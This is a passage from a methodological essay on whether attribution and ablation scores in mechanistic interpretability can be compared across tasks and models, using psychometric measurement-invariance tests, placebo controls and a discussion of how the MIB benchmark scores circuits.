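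$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum I\right|}{\sum |I|}$$

where $I$ is the component's effect on one prompt pair. The ratio is 1 for this head. But it is also about 0.9 for pure noise over 100 prompts, so a high ratio doesn't establish that a component has real effects in both directions. One way to separate the two is to patch each clean prompt from several corrupted prompts, average those effects, take the absolute value, and only then average over clean prompts. With 25 corrupted prompts per clean prompt, noise of 0.3 between them would add about 0.05 instead of 0.24.

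Summing absolute scores over edges makes the bias worse. *Beyond Patching* (2026) says that edge attribution patching scores a whole unit by summing the absolute scores of its edges. If each edge has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a head with 200 edges scores about 1.6 on average from noise alone, and a head with 800 edges in a larger model scores about 6.4. If the signed scores were summed first, the noise in the totals would have standard deviations of only about 0.14 and 0.28.

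How much this matters depends on how noise compares with the largest scores. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the middle half of the attribution scores lay within 0.0003 of zero when the method approximated restoring clean activations, and within 0.00005 when it approximated corrupting them. Some scores in the first setting reached about 1.2. Taking absolute values there would barely affect a comparison of the top components, but it could affect an average over all components. Noise also makes circuits harder to find. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that techniques that filter out components with unstable contributions were among the most effective.

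Absolute totals can mislead even without noise. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured what single neurons and attention channels add to the predicted word's logit in 18 models. The contributions against the prediction added up to a median of seven times the net contribution, and 20 times in the main model. A single prediction rested on 3,000 to 200,000 components when counted by absolute value, but on dozens when counted by net contribution. The negative contributions to a word that lost looked much like those to words that were never serious candidates, so most of them seem to be background activity. A model with more background activity would have higher absolute scores whatever the task.

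### What counts as no contribution

Every ablation score compares a component's activation with a substitute, and the choice of substitute affects the intercept. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and its deviation from that average on a given prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that adds 0.3 to the output metric on every prompt scores 0.3 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation. Which score is right depends on whether constant contributions count as importance. But if heads' average outputs are near zero in one model and far from zero in another, the two methods' intercepts will differ only in the second model.

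Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, found that the effects of zero and mean ablation correlated more closely in some models than in others. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, they ablated the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In five models, average activations were close to zero, and the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2 XL, where average activations were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

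The substitute doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of the dataset.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* replaces a component's output with the constant that raises the loss least. Any further increase from using zero, mean or resampled activations comes from what the paper calls spoofing, in which the substitute gives later layers misleading input. If zero ablation raises the loss by 0.5 and the best constant raises it by 0.2, spoofing accounts for the other 0.3. A component whose output never changes carries no information about the prompt. Optimal ablation correctly gives it a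 score of no more than zero, but zero ablation may give it a high one. If spoofing is worse in one context, ablation scores will be higher there even if the components carry the same information.

*Beyond Patching* warns that when activations are resampled, the corrupted prompt should differ from the clean one only in the feature that matters for the task, and match it in form, length and tokenization. If the grammar pairs differ by one letter and the geography pairs by half a sentence, more components will respond to incidental differences on the geography task than on the grammar task.

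Integrated gradients need a baseline input. In the version that Li and Subramani use, the corrupted prompt is also the baseline. For a function of one number, the method returns the output at the clean input minus the output at the baseline. If the function squares its input, clean inputs of 3 and 4 score 9 and 16 from a baseline of 0, and 8 and 15 from a baseline of 1. Changing the baseline from 0 to 1 lowers both scores by 1, so only the intercept changes. When several inputs interact, changing the baseline can also change the loadings.

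Fixing the two ends of the output scale doesn't guarantee equal intercepts either. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares problems written in digits with ones written in words. It sets the model's preference for the right answer to 0 on a prompt with the arithmetic sign flipped and 1 on the original. This puts the formats on a common output scale, but a component that plays no part in the calculation could still score 0 in one format and 0.1 in the other.

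### How faithfulness changes with the ablation

In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much these choices affect the scores of whole circuits. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit, whose published faithfulness was 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the figure substantially. Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token instead of only the positions that the circuit left out. Ablating edges at specific positions best matches the circuit as its discoverers described it, and this gave a median well over 100%, meaning that on most prompts the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. The number of prompts used to compute the average activations also affected the score.

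Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer built from a known program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection scores zero. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. On IOI, they recommend zero ablation when the circuit includes the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation when that decision is treated as given.

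Later work has partly standardised the procedure. Mueller and colleagues evaluate every circuit in their 2025 benchmark by resampling from fixed counterfactual prompts. They also tested how the substitute used to find a circuit affects its quality, measured as the distance from the full model's behaviour across circuit sizes (0 is best). For GPT-2 small on IOI, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal constants. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the scores were 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. Counterfactual activations had an advantage because the evaluation also used them, but the advantage was much larger for GPT-2 small than for Qwen. A comparison of the two models would therefore depend on the substitute, since GPT-2 small scores better than Qwen with counterfactual activations but worse with the other two.

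Zero ablation remains difficult to interpret. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, repeated its tests with zeros in place of averages and found that faithfulness varied more. In Llama-3B, a control set of heads labelled "Near-zero" did well when the researchers kept it and zeroed everything else, but removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit. The study suggests that faithfulness under zero ablation can partly reflect the removal of heads that interfere with the task. Oskin found that keeping more components sometimes preserved fewer predictions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share preserved was 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% as the kept set grew. A larger set that contains a working circuit shouldn't do worse, so some of these scores probably reflect how the model behaves when most of its parts are missing.

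### Measuring the intercept at a true zero

Interpretability researchers can measure a method's intercept directly by finding or building components that have no effect and seeing what score the method gives them. Psychologists have to infer intercepts from the agreement between questions, because they can't recruit a respondent known to have exactly zero opposition to immigration.

Some components can't affect the output. For example, in a model's last layer, a head's output at any position before the final one can't influence the next word, so activation patching gives it a score of exactly zero. If another method gives it 0.1 in one model and 0.3 in another, that method has unequal intercepts and probably measures something other than an effect on the output.

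A disconnected component also has no noise, so it can't reveal the bias from absolute values. For that, the analyst can use placebo pairs, in which both prompts call for the same answer. "The keys on the cabinet" and "The keys on the table" both lead to "are", so any score a head gets from patching between them comes from incidental wording. The placebo pairs should contain about as much incidental variation as the real ones. In a similar control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and searched for responsive units in two separate halves of the data. The two sets overlapped by 1.03%, about what chance would give, compared with 63% to 95% for real grammatical contrasts.

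Suppose placebo pairs give these average scores for methods A, B and C:

| Method | Placebo score, contexts 1 and 2 | Mean minus placebo, contexts 1 and 2 | Divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.10 and 0.60 | 0.1 and 0.6 |
| B | −0.08 and −0.08 | 0.08 and 0.48 | 0.1 and 0.6 |
| C | 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.1 and 0.6 |

Only C's placebo score changed, and it changed by 0.25, the amount the scalar test left unexplained, so C is the method that changed. After subtracting the placebo scores, the analyst finds that all three methods imply a shift of 0.5. The corrected scores have a true zero, so the analyst can also say that average importance is six times as high in context 2. Subtracting the placebo score assumes that it applies equally to all components. This is false if C takes absolute values, in which case the analyst should recompute C from signed scores.

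When components are the indicators, the zero has to come from prompts that don't engage the mechanism. For the name movers, these could be prompts with three different names, so that neither of the first two is the right answer. A head's average score on such prompts estimates its intercept.

### Random components as a control

Many studies compare a chosen set of components with a random set of the same size. This control is useful, but removing random components can also affect performance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by about 6% on GSM8K and 0.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The effect of removing random heads may therefore differ between the two tasks, although the standard deviation on GSM8K was almost as large as the drop.

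The floor can also change with the ablation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points when they zeroed the selected units and by 7.9 when they replaced their activations with averages. For random units, the losses were 1.7 and 5.8 points. Zeroing the selected units therefore reduced accuracy by 5.9 points more than zeroing random ones, but the difference was only 2.1 points under mean ablation, even though the raw losses for the selected units were nearly identical.

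Size matters as well:

| Share of units set to zero | Loss from selected units | Loss from random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 points | 1.0 point | 4.4 points |
| 1% | 7.6 points | 1.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 5% | 15.2 points | 12.7 points | 2.5 points |

Ablating 5% of units does the most damage, but most of that damage would happen whichever units the researcher chose. Random controls should therefore match the selected components in number, and preferably also in layer and output size.

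On Mueller and colleagues' measure of distance from the full model, random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on every language model and task, so the floor was similar across contexts. Differences between contexts much larger than 0.07 are therefore unlikely to come from the floor alone.

But subtracting a random control can't support a claim about the average head. Randomly chosen heads have the same expected score as the average head, so the expected difference is zero in every context. The subtraction makes sense only for a selected set, such as a circuit, and claims about all components need a score with a true zero.

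### Untrained copies of each model

An untrained copy has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights, so it has learned nothing about the task. If it scores highly, the score must come from the architecture or the method.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher trains an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, then changes a variable in both the network and the algorithm and counts how often their outputs match. With flexible nonlinear maps, untrained Pythia models scored 100% on IOI. The trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, scored lower than their untrained copies. With these maps, a perfect score is almost no evidence of what a model has learned, and subtracting the untrained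 score from the trained one could give a negative result.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists for any network and any algorithm. One assumption is that the network solves the task, so the proof doesn't cover untrained models, and the result for those comes from experiments. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a researcher could learn such a map from limited data. In Pythia-410M, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training. An untrained copy is therefore a useful baseline for linear maps, but with flexible maps it already scores too high for a trained model to do much better.

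A high score can also be a symptom of poor training. Oskin trained eight copies of a small model, three of which failed to reach the quality of the others. On a measure of how well a neuron's weights identify the words that activate it, the failed copies scored 41 to 49 and the successful ones 34 to 38. The failed copies had less varied internal representations, which apparently made them easier to read.

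For activation patching, untrained copies are a less informative control than placebo pairs run on the trained model. A model with random weights barely prefers one answer to another, so patching it changes the logit difference very little. The control would therefore suggest an intercept near zero for almost any model and miss noise or constant contributions that appear during training. Untrained copies are most useful for methods that fit an additional map or read scores directly from the weights.

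## What a failed or passed test permits

In psychology, invariance tests fail more often than they pass. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) examined 929 comparisons and found that only 4% had been tested for invariance. Of its 174 new tests, 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. Attribution scores will probably do no better, since some attribution methods barely agree with one another.

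The claims a researcher can still make depend on which test failed. If the configural test fails, no statistical correction helps, because all the corrections assume that the indicators reflect the same factor. If only the scalar test fails, spreads are still comparable, and so are gaps between components, because the intercept cancels out. Suppose a method with a loading of 1 in both contexts gives late and early heads average scores of 0.5 and 0.2 on grammar, and 0.9 and 0.3 on geography. The gap is 0.3 on grammar and 0.6 on geography, whatever the two intercepts are. This holds only if the method treats early and late heads alike, which gradient methods may not do.

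Comparing average importance after a failed scalar test, or spreads after a failed metric test, takes a further assumption about which parameters changed.

### Five methods and three answers

Suppose five attribution methods, P, Q, R, S and T, have loadings of 1 on both a grammar task and a geography task. The average scores of P, Q and R are 0.1 lower on geography than on grammar, while the average for S is 0.3 higher and the average for T is 0.5 higher. The scalar test fails because a change in average importance alone would shift all five averages by the same amount.

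With partial invariance, the analyst lets the intercepts of S and T differ between the tasks and keeps the other three equal. The estimated shift is then −0.1. This assumes that P, Q and R are the methods that stayed the same. In practice, analysts often free whichever parameter improves the fit most.

Alignment automates a similar choice. It starts from the configural model and, without changing its fit, looks for factor averages and variances that make most parameters nearly equal and a few very different. A common version penalises each difference by its square root, so one difference of 0.4 adds 0.63 to the penalty, while four differences of 0.1 add 1.26 in total. In this example, alignment also gives −0.1.

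Bayesian approximate invariance assumes that every parameter may differ a little. The analyst specifies in advance that the differences follow a normal distribution, usually a narrow one, centered on zero. Leitgöb and colleagues describe the assumed differences as small and substantively insignificant. The model treats no method as an outlier, so if all five are equally precise, the estimate is close to their average change, 0.1.

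The analyst could also link the tasks through an anchor, an indicator known or assumed to behave identically in both. If S is the anchor, the shift is 0.3.

| Approach | Assumption | Shift in importance | Intercept change: P, Q, R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial invariance | P, Q and R stayed the same | −0.1 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Alignment | Most stayed the same, a few changed a lot | −0.1 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
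| Bayesian approximate invariance | All changed a little, in either direction | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Anchor S | S stayed the same | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |

Each row reproduces the observed averages, but the rows differ on whether heads matter more or less for geography. Under a rule of thumb for alignment, the result is acceptable if no more than 25% of the parameters differ. Here two of the ten loadings and intercepts differ, so alignment would pass, but passing doesn't show that −0.1 is correct.

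Robitzsch (2023), in *To Check or Not to Check?*, warns that once full invariance fails, the data can't test these alternatives against each other, so the researcher has to choose. Partial invariance assumes that a few parameters differ and the rest are exactly equal, which Robitzsch expects to be "as rare as unicorns" in applied research. This may be more common for attribution scores, because a single cause, such as taking absolute values, can affect one method and not the others. But the analyst needs evidence of that cause, and a three-to-two majority of methods isn't enough.

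Reporting the result under every defensible assumption is often worthwhile. If all five changes had been 0.3 higher, the estimated shifts would have been 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The size would still be uncertain, but the direction would be clear unless something had raised all five intercepts together. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the five methods as a sample from all reasonable methods and count their disagreement as error. In the original example, this gives a shift of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.13, which is compatible with no shift.

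### Keeping every method

Robitzsch would allow groups to be compared after a failed test, provided that the set of items is fixed. A violation means that a subset of the items would give a different answer, which doesn't matter if the claim concerns the full set. Robitzsch adds that researchers should remove an item only if they can explain why its different behaviour is irrelevant to what they want to measure, because removing it on statistical grounds alone changes the research question.

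A benchmark for interpretability could fix a set of methods in the same way. With the five methods above, the average change would be 0.1, but that figure would describe only those five methods, since dropping T would reduce it to zero. Psychologists choose questions to cover the concept they want to measure, whereas interpretability researchers mostly choose methods that are well known and need little compute. I therefore expect a fixed set to be useful for tracking results but weak as a definition of importance.

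Partial invariance has another problem when there are more than two contexts, because different pairs of contexts may be compared using different methods. Suppose an analyst compares grammar, geography and arithmetic with four methods, and frees the first method's intercept on grammar, the second's on geography and the third's on arithmetic. Comparing grammar with geography then relies mainly on the third and fourth methods, while comparing geography with arithmetic relies mainly on the first and fourth. If the methods capture slightly different things, a ranking of the three tasks mixes several kinds of importance. Alignment can cause the same problem without the analyst noticing, because it effectively ignores the outliers in each context.

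### What could serve as an anchor

Survey researchers sometimes ask every respondent to rate the same fictional person. If Germans and Americans rate that person differently, they are probably using the scale differently. Interpretability researchers can similarly insert an artificial component with a known effect into the model.

For example, the analyst could insert two artificial components that write to the residual stream on clean prompts and add nothing on corrupted ones. The first raises the logit difference by exactly 1. The second raises both answers' logits equally, so the difference doesn't change. Suppose method S, with signs set so that helpful components score positively, gives these components 1.1 and 0.1 on grammar, and 1.5 and 0.5 on geography. Its loading is 1 on both tasks, but its intercept rises from 0.1 to 0.5. This matches the first row of the table and rules out S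 as an anchor. If S had given the same two scores on both tasks, the anchor row would apply.

The artificial components need calibrating separately in each context, because normalisation and self-repair can change their effect. They should also be placed at several depths, because one placed just before the output bypasses the later layers, where gradient methods are most likely to be inaccurate. An artificial component may still be simpler than a real head, so graded interventions on real heads are a useful second check.

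Synthetic models with known circuits, such as those in *InterpBench*, are weaker anchors. If a method gives unequal scores to equally important components in a synthetic model, the analyst has good reason to distrust it. But a method that does well on synthetic models could still have a different loading in a large language model, which has more layers and more backup components.

When the indicators are model components, an anchor would be a head that responds identically in both prompt sets. The analyst could look for one by strengthening the same upstream signal by the same amount in each set and checking which heads' scores rise equally.

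### Comparing ranks or reporting contexts separately

Ranking heads within each context doesn't require equal loadings or intercepts across contexts. If a method's loading is positive in both contexts, more important heads get higher expected scores in each. A researcher can therefore say that a head ranks first on grammar and fifth on geography. The head could still matter equally for both tasks, for example if its effect is 0.4 on each and four other heads have larger effects on geography.

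The method still has to treat all components alike within each context. If two heads have importances of 0.5 and 0.4, and self-repair hides 70% of the first head's effect, their ablation scores are 0.15 and 0.4, and the order reverses. Most heads score near zero, so small amounts of noise can also reorder them. It is safer to compare only the highest-ranked heads and check how much their ranks change between random halves of one task's prompts. Comparing the ranks of individual heads between models requires matching components first, but a researcher can say without matching that the top ten heads lie in later layers in one model than in the other.

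Reporting each context separately requires the fewest assumptions. The researcher gives the scores, metric and ablation for each task, and makes no claim about which task has more important heads.

*Don't let MI be misunderstood* argues that researchers should treat non-invariance as a chance to learn about a construct and its measurement, and proposes using causal diagrams to reason about its causes. In the Pythia models, for instance, the ratio between ablation scores and direct contributions changes, which makes the ablation scores hard to compare but also shows that compensation differs between models. An analyst who measures that compensation could include it in the statistical model as a cause of the ablation scores.

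### Whether comparisons need invariance

Some social scientists think that invariance tests reject useful measures. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-Invariance?* (2021) that much non-invariance between countries comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. On a scale from 1 to 7, the variance can reach 9 if the average answer is 4, but only 0.59 if the average is 1.1. Answers with little variance tend to have small covariances and loadings, even if respondents in different countries understand the questions the same way.

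Welzel and colleagues prefer to judge a measure by its links to variables that it should in theory predict. They found that non-invariance did not affect these links. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), they defended this position against two critical replies.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) makes a similar case with an eight-item scale of how fair people think their society is, used in 30 countries. In the alignment analysis, 52% of the parameters differed between countries. Alignment reduced the standard deviation of the countries' scores from 0.70 to 0.14, and moved Türkiye, Serbia and Greece from among the lowest scores to slightly above India. The raw scores correlated at 0.60 with an index of government quality. They predicted this index and an index of social mobility better than the aligned scores did, so alignment seems to have removed real differences between countries.

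The paper also argues that psychometricians developed invariance testing to help select individuals fairly, and that comparisons between societies have a different purpose. Bratt (2025) is more moderate in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, calling invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of composite scores.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, 2022) reply that checking a measure against external variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. They also point out that factor models for ordered categories can handle answers near the end of a scale. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (*Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, 2022) add that biased scores can produce the expected correlations.

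*The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, tested this with a simulation based on the same kind of data. Differences in intercepts generally made the correlations between countries' scores and external indices weaker and less stable. But they inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct, and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction. A correlation as strong as 0.60 could therefore reflect real differences, bias or both.

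### External checks on attribution scores

The argument about fixed end points also applies to attribution scores measured in probabilities, with different consequences. If every method uses probabilities, all their scores shrink by about the same factor on confident prompts, so the metric test can pass while importance appears much more spread out on the uncertain task. If only some methods use probabilities, the test fails. Unlike a survey researcher, the analyst can recompute the scores as logit differences and check whether the problem disappears.

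Correlations with external variables are a poor check when there are few contexts. A study of 30 countries has 30 points to correlate, but many interpretability papers compare only two or three tasks, and two points that differ on both variables always correlate perfectly. The two variables may also share a bias. Suppose heads are equally important on three tasks, but the model's output is more fragile on each successive task. The average attribution scores might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the accuracy lost when the heads are ablated might be 10, 15 and 20 points. The correlation is 1, although the heads are equally important on all three tasks.

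Interventions like the graded ones used to check loadings are a better external check. If the scores correctly predict, in logits, how a new intervention changes the output on both tasks, the researcher can compare the predicted effects without a factor model. A high correlation between scores and effects within each task isn't enough, because a unit of score could still correspond to 1 logit on one task and 2 on the other.

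For claims about output effects, this largely answers Meuleman and colleagues' objection, because the external variable is the quantity the claim is about and the researcher measures it directly. The objection still applies to claims about importance in a broader sense. Suppose a head scores 0.4 on both tasks. Mean ablation changes the output by 0.4 on both, but zero ablation changes it by 0.4 on grammar and 0.7 on geography. Mean ablation therefore supports comparing the scores, while zero ablation counts against it. To choose between them, the researcher has to decide which ablation measures importance in the same way on both tasks, which is the question the invariance test was meant to address.

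### Whether passing is enough: the gavagai experiment

The psychologist John Protzko tested whether a scale can pass an invariance test when the two groups answer questions about different things. All 1,500 participants answered five questions about free will. Then 782 chosen at random also answered five questions about the meaning of life, while the other 718 answered the same five questions with the nonsense word "gavagai" in place of the concept. Protzko treated both versions as one scale and tested it for invariance between the groups.

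The table gives the results of fitting a two-factor model to these data. The last column gives the results of the same test with random numbers in place of the gavagai answers.

| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | CFI with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 272.5 | 68 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| Metric | 302.1 | 76 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Scalar | 359.6 | 84 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
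| Strict | 1039.2 | 94 | 0.922 | 0.649 |

The scale passes the metric and scalar tests by the usual CFI cutoff but fails both by chi-square, which rises by 29.7 at the metric step and 57.5 at the scalar step. A rise above 15.5 is significant at the 5% level. Strict invariance, which also requires equal error variances, fails on both criteria. Protzko concluded that passing invariance tests doesn't show that a scale measures the same thing in both groups.

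The word "gavagai" may not have been meaningless to the participants either. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, gave 610 people eight questions about intelligence with "gavagai" as the central term. Of these, 81.3% gave the word a meaning, and their answers had a very different factor structure from everyone else's. In Protzko's data, answers to the gavagai questions were more consistent than answers to the real ones, with standardised loadings of 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.81 to 0.93.

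The random numbers are a more serious problem for the CFI cutoff, because they certainly measure nothing. They pass because the model can set the factor's variance in that group to about zero, and the loadings there can then take any value without affecting the fit. The metric model estimated a slightly negative variance, which is impossible. Attribution scores could pass the same way if one context were an untrained model whose scores are mostly noise. Before accepting a pass, the analyst should check that the factor's variance is clearly above zero in both contexts.

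### Five experiments in reply

*Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) defends the tests with five experiments. The first has the same design as Protzko's, and the paper reports that the gavagai questions severely violated invariance. The disagreement with Protzko is therefore mainly about how strict the test should be.

In the second and third experiments, participants watched a video explaining the rules behind figural matrices, a type of visual puzzle, or an irrelevant video. They then took matrix and intelligence tests. Those who had learned the rules did better on the matrices than their intelligence would predict, and invariance between the groups failed. The last two experiments used interventions to strengthen a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. Invariance held between the treatment and control groups before the intervention but not after it.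 It also held over time in the control group but not in the treatment group.

These experiments are good evidence that the tests can detect a known change in what one indicator measures, but weaker evidence that a pass means nothing has changed. The videos affected the matrices but not the other tests, which is the kind of change that invariance tests are designed to find. Robitzsch points out that invariance tests don't detect an influence that affects all the items equally.

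Requiring strict invariance wouldn't solve this, and it is a poor fit for attribution scores because their error variances depend on the number of prompts. If scores are averaged over 100 prompts on one task and 400 on the other, the sampling variance is four times as large on the first, even if the methods work identically on both.

Researchers can use an artificial component of known effect to detect some influences that the invariance test misses. If the component adds exactly 1 logit on both tasks, but every method scores it 1 on grammar and 1.3 on geography, all the loadings have changed together.

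Researchers could also run a version of the gavagai experiment on a language model. They would score heads on grammar prompts twice, once for the logit difference between "are" and "is" and once for the difference between two irrelevant words, such as "lamp" and "river". The methods might well agree about which heads affect each difference and pass all three tests. In the methods-as-indicators design, that result would be correct, because the factor is importance for whichever output the researcher chose. Passing would let researchers compare how strongly heads affect the two outputs, but it wouldn't show that the heads perform the same function in both cases.

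The experiments in the reply suggest a way to measure how strongly a pass supports equal loadings. The analyst randomly splits one task's prompts in half, multiplies one method's scores in one half by 1.2, runs the metric test, and repeats this for many splits. If the test detects the change in only 30% of the splits, then a pass when comparing grammar with geography doesn't rule out a 20% difference in that method's loading.

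## How published comparisons fare against the three conditions

Until researchers run the full invariance tests, readers have to judge a comparison from whatever evidence the paper contains. Four steps are usually enough:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the quantity and the contexts.
2. Find the level of invariance that the claim needs.
3. List the evidence in the paper that could have exposed a failure at that level.
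4. Give a verdict: met, partly met, untested or failed.

| Claim | Level needed |
|---|---|
| Method A scores higher than method B on the same task and model | None, if both use the same prompts, output metric and ablation |
| The same mechanism operates in both contexts | Configural |
| Importance varies more in one context | Metric |
| Components are more important on average in one context | Scalar |
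| Components are twice as important in one context | Scalar, plus a true zero |

Comparing two methods within one context needs less because anything that stretches or shifts the evaluation scale there does so for both.

A condition is "met" if the authors ran a check that would probably have exposed a failure and found none. It is "partly met" if the check covers only some of the ways the condition could fail, "untested" if there is no such check, and "failed" if the evidence contradicts it. It helps to fix these definitions before reading a paper, because readers can judge the same paper differently. When Lin and Liu had two people code 30 interpretability papers from their titles and abstracts, the coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, where 1 is perfect.

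### How the benchmark scores a circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares circuit-finding methods on 12 task-model pairs. The tasks are IOI, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard school science questions. MIB does not test every model on every task. GPT-2 small, for instance, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so MIB uses it only for IOI.

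Each method ranks a model's components. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1% and patches everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt. It repeats this at nine larger sizes, up to the whole model, and computes the faithfulness $f$ of each circuit as a share of the full model's logit difference. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

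Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the components. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the CPR is suited to finding components that help the model do the task, and the CMD to explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

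The two scores can disagree about whether a result has improved. If every circuit behaves exactly like the full model, the CPR is 1 and the CMD is 0. If faithfulness is instead 3 for the circuits with 20% and 50% of the components, and 1 at every other size, the CPR rises to 2.2, which looks much better, but the CMD rises to 1.2, which is worse than the score of about 0.75 that a random ranking gets.

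Another weakness of the CMD is that it can penalize correct scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method may correctly give large absolute scores to components that work against the answer. Those components then enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness, which worsens the CMD.

Mueller and colleagues designed the scores to compare methods, not individual circuits, and note that nobody can work out the best and worst possible values for a realistic network. Like Miller and colleagues, they say that the ablation helps to define the task. For example, if the counterfactual prompt replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the model has to choose the right name over a random name.

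### What an average of 2.06 means

The method from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the benchmark's official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random circuit size, partly patches the components that currently rank too low to fit, and adjusts all the scores to preserve the original answer. Because the size keeps changing, a single ranking has to work for both small and large circuits.

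The leaderboard result uses edges. With whole heads and MLP blocks as components, the method's CPR on the public test set was:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| Addition | – | – | – | 1.67 |
| Subtraction | – | – | – | 1.52 |
| Multiple choice | – | 1.77 | 2.28 | 2.76 |
| Science, easy | – | – | 2.16 | 2.17 |
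| Science, hard | – | – | – | 2.99 |

The average of 2.06, taken over circuit sizes and the 12 pairs, means that the circuits moved the logit difference about twice as far from its corrupted value as the full model did, not that they were twice as good.

The average depends on the mix of pairs. Half of them use Llama, and weighting the four models equally would give 1.92. The average also depends on the size of the full model's effect on each task. For example, if a circuit moves the logit difference by 6 on each of two tasks, and the full model moves it by 4 on the first and 2 on the second, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.5 on the first and 3 on the second.

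Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in the CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor ones at others. The ten sizes are also spaced roughly logarithmically, but the area is computed on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate. By the benchmark's formula, the circuit with half the components has a weight of 40%, while those with 2% or fewer have a combined weight of 3.4%. The full model has a weight of 25% and always scores 1, which is why even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25.

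They therefore add a second measure, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The gaps between tasks almost disappear on this measure. Llama's CPR is twice as high on hard science questions as on subtraction, but its compactness is 0.51 on the science questions and 0.50 on subtraction. Across all 12 pairs, compactness ranges only from 0.40 to 0.51.

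Changing the type of component also reorders the pairs. On the validation set, the edge scores run from 2.53 to 10.59, and their rank correlation with the head-and-block scores is only 0.30. GPT-2 small on IOI comes first with edges and seventh with heads and blocks. Gemma's multiple-choice score falls from third to eleventh. The two orders needn't match, since edge circuits are different objects, but they give different answers about where the method found the best circuit. A claim that the circuits for hard science are twice as good as those for subtraction would get a verdict of failed, though Arora and colleagues don't make that claim.

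Retraining also adds noise. Over three seeds, the hard science score averages 2.50 (standard deviation 0.43) instead of 2.99, which puts it below multiple choice on the same model. Most other scores barely change.

### Comparing methods on the same task

Arora and colleagues mainly claim that their method finds better circuits than earlier methods, and they support this by comparing methods within each pair. With heads and blocks, their method had a higher CPR than nearly every baseline on all 12 pairs. Inflated scores on some tasks would not change this result, since both methods would benefit. The closest baseline, which combines several separately trained masks, had a lower CPR than their method on 10 of the 12 pairs.

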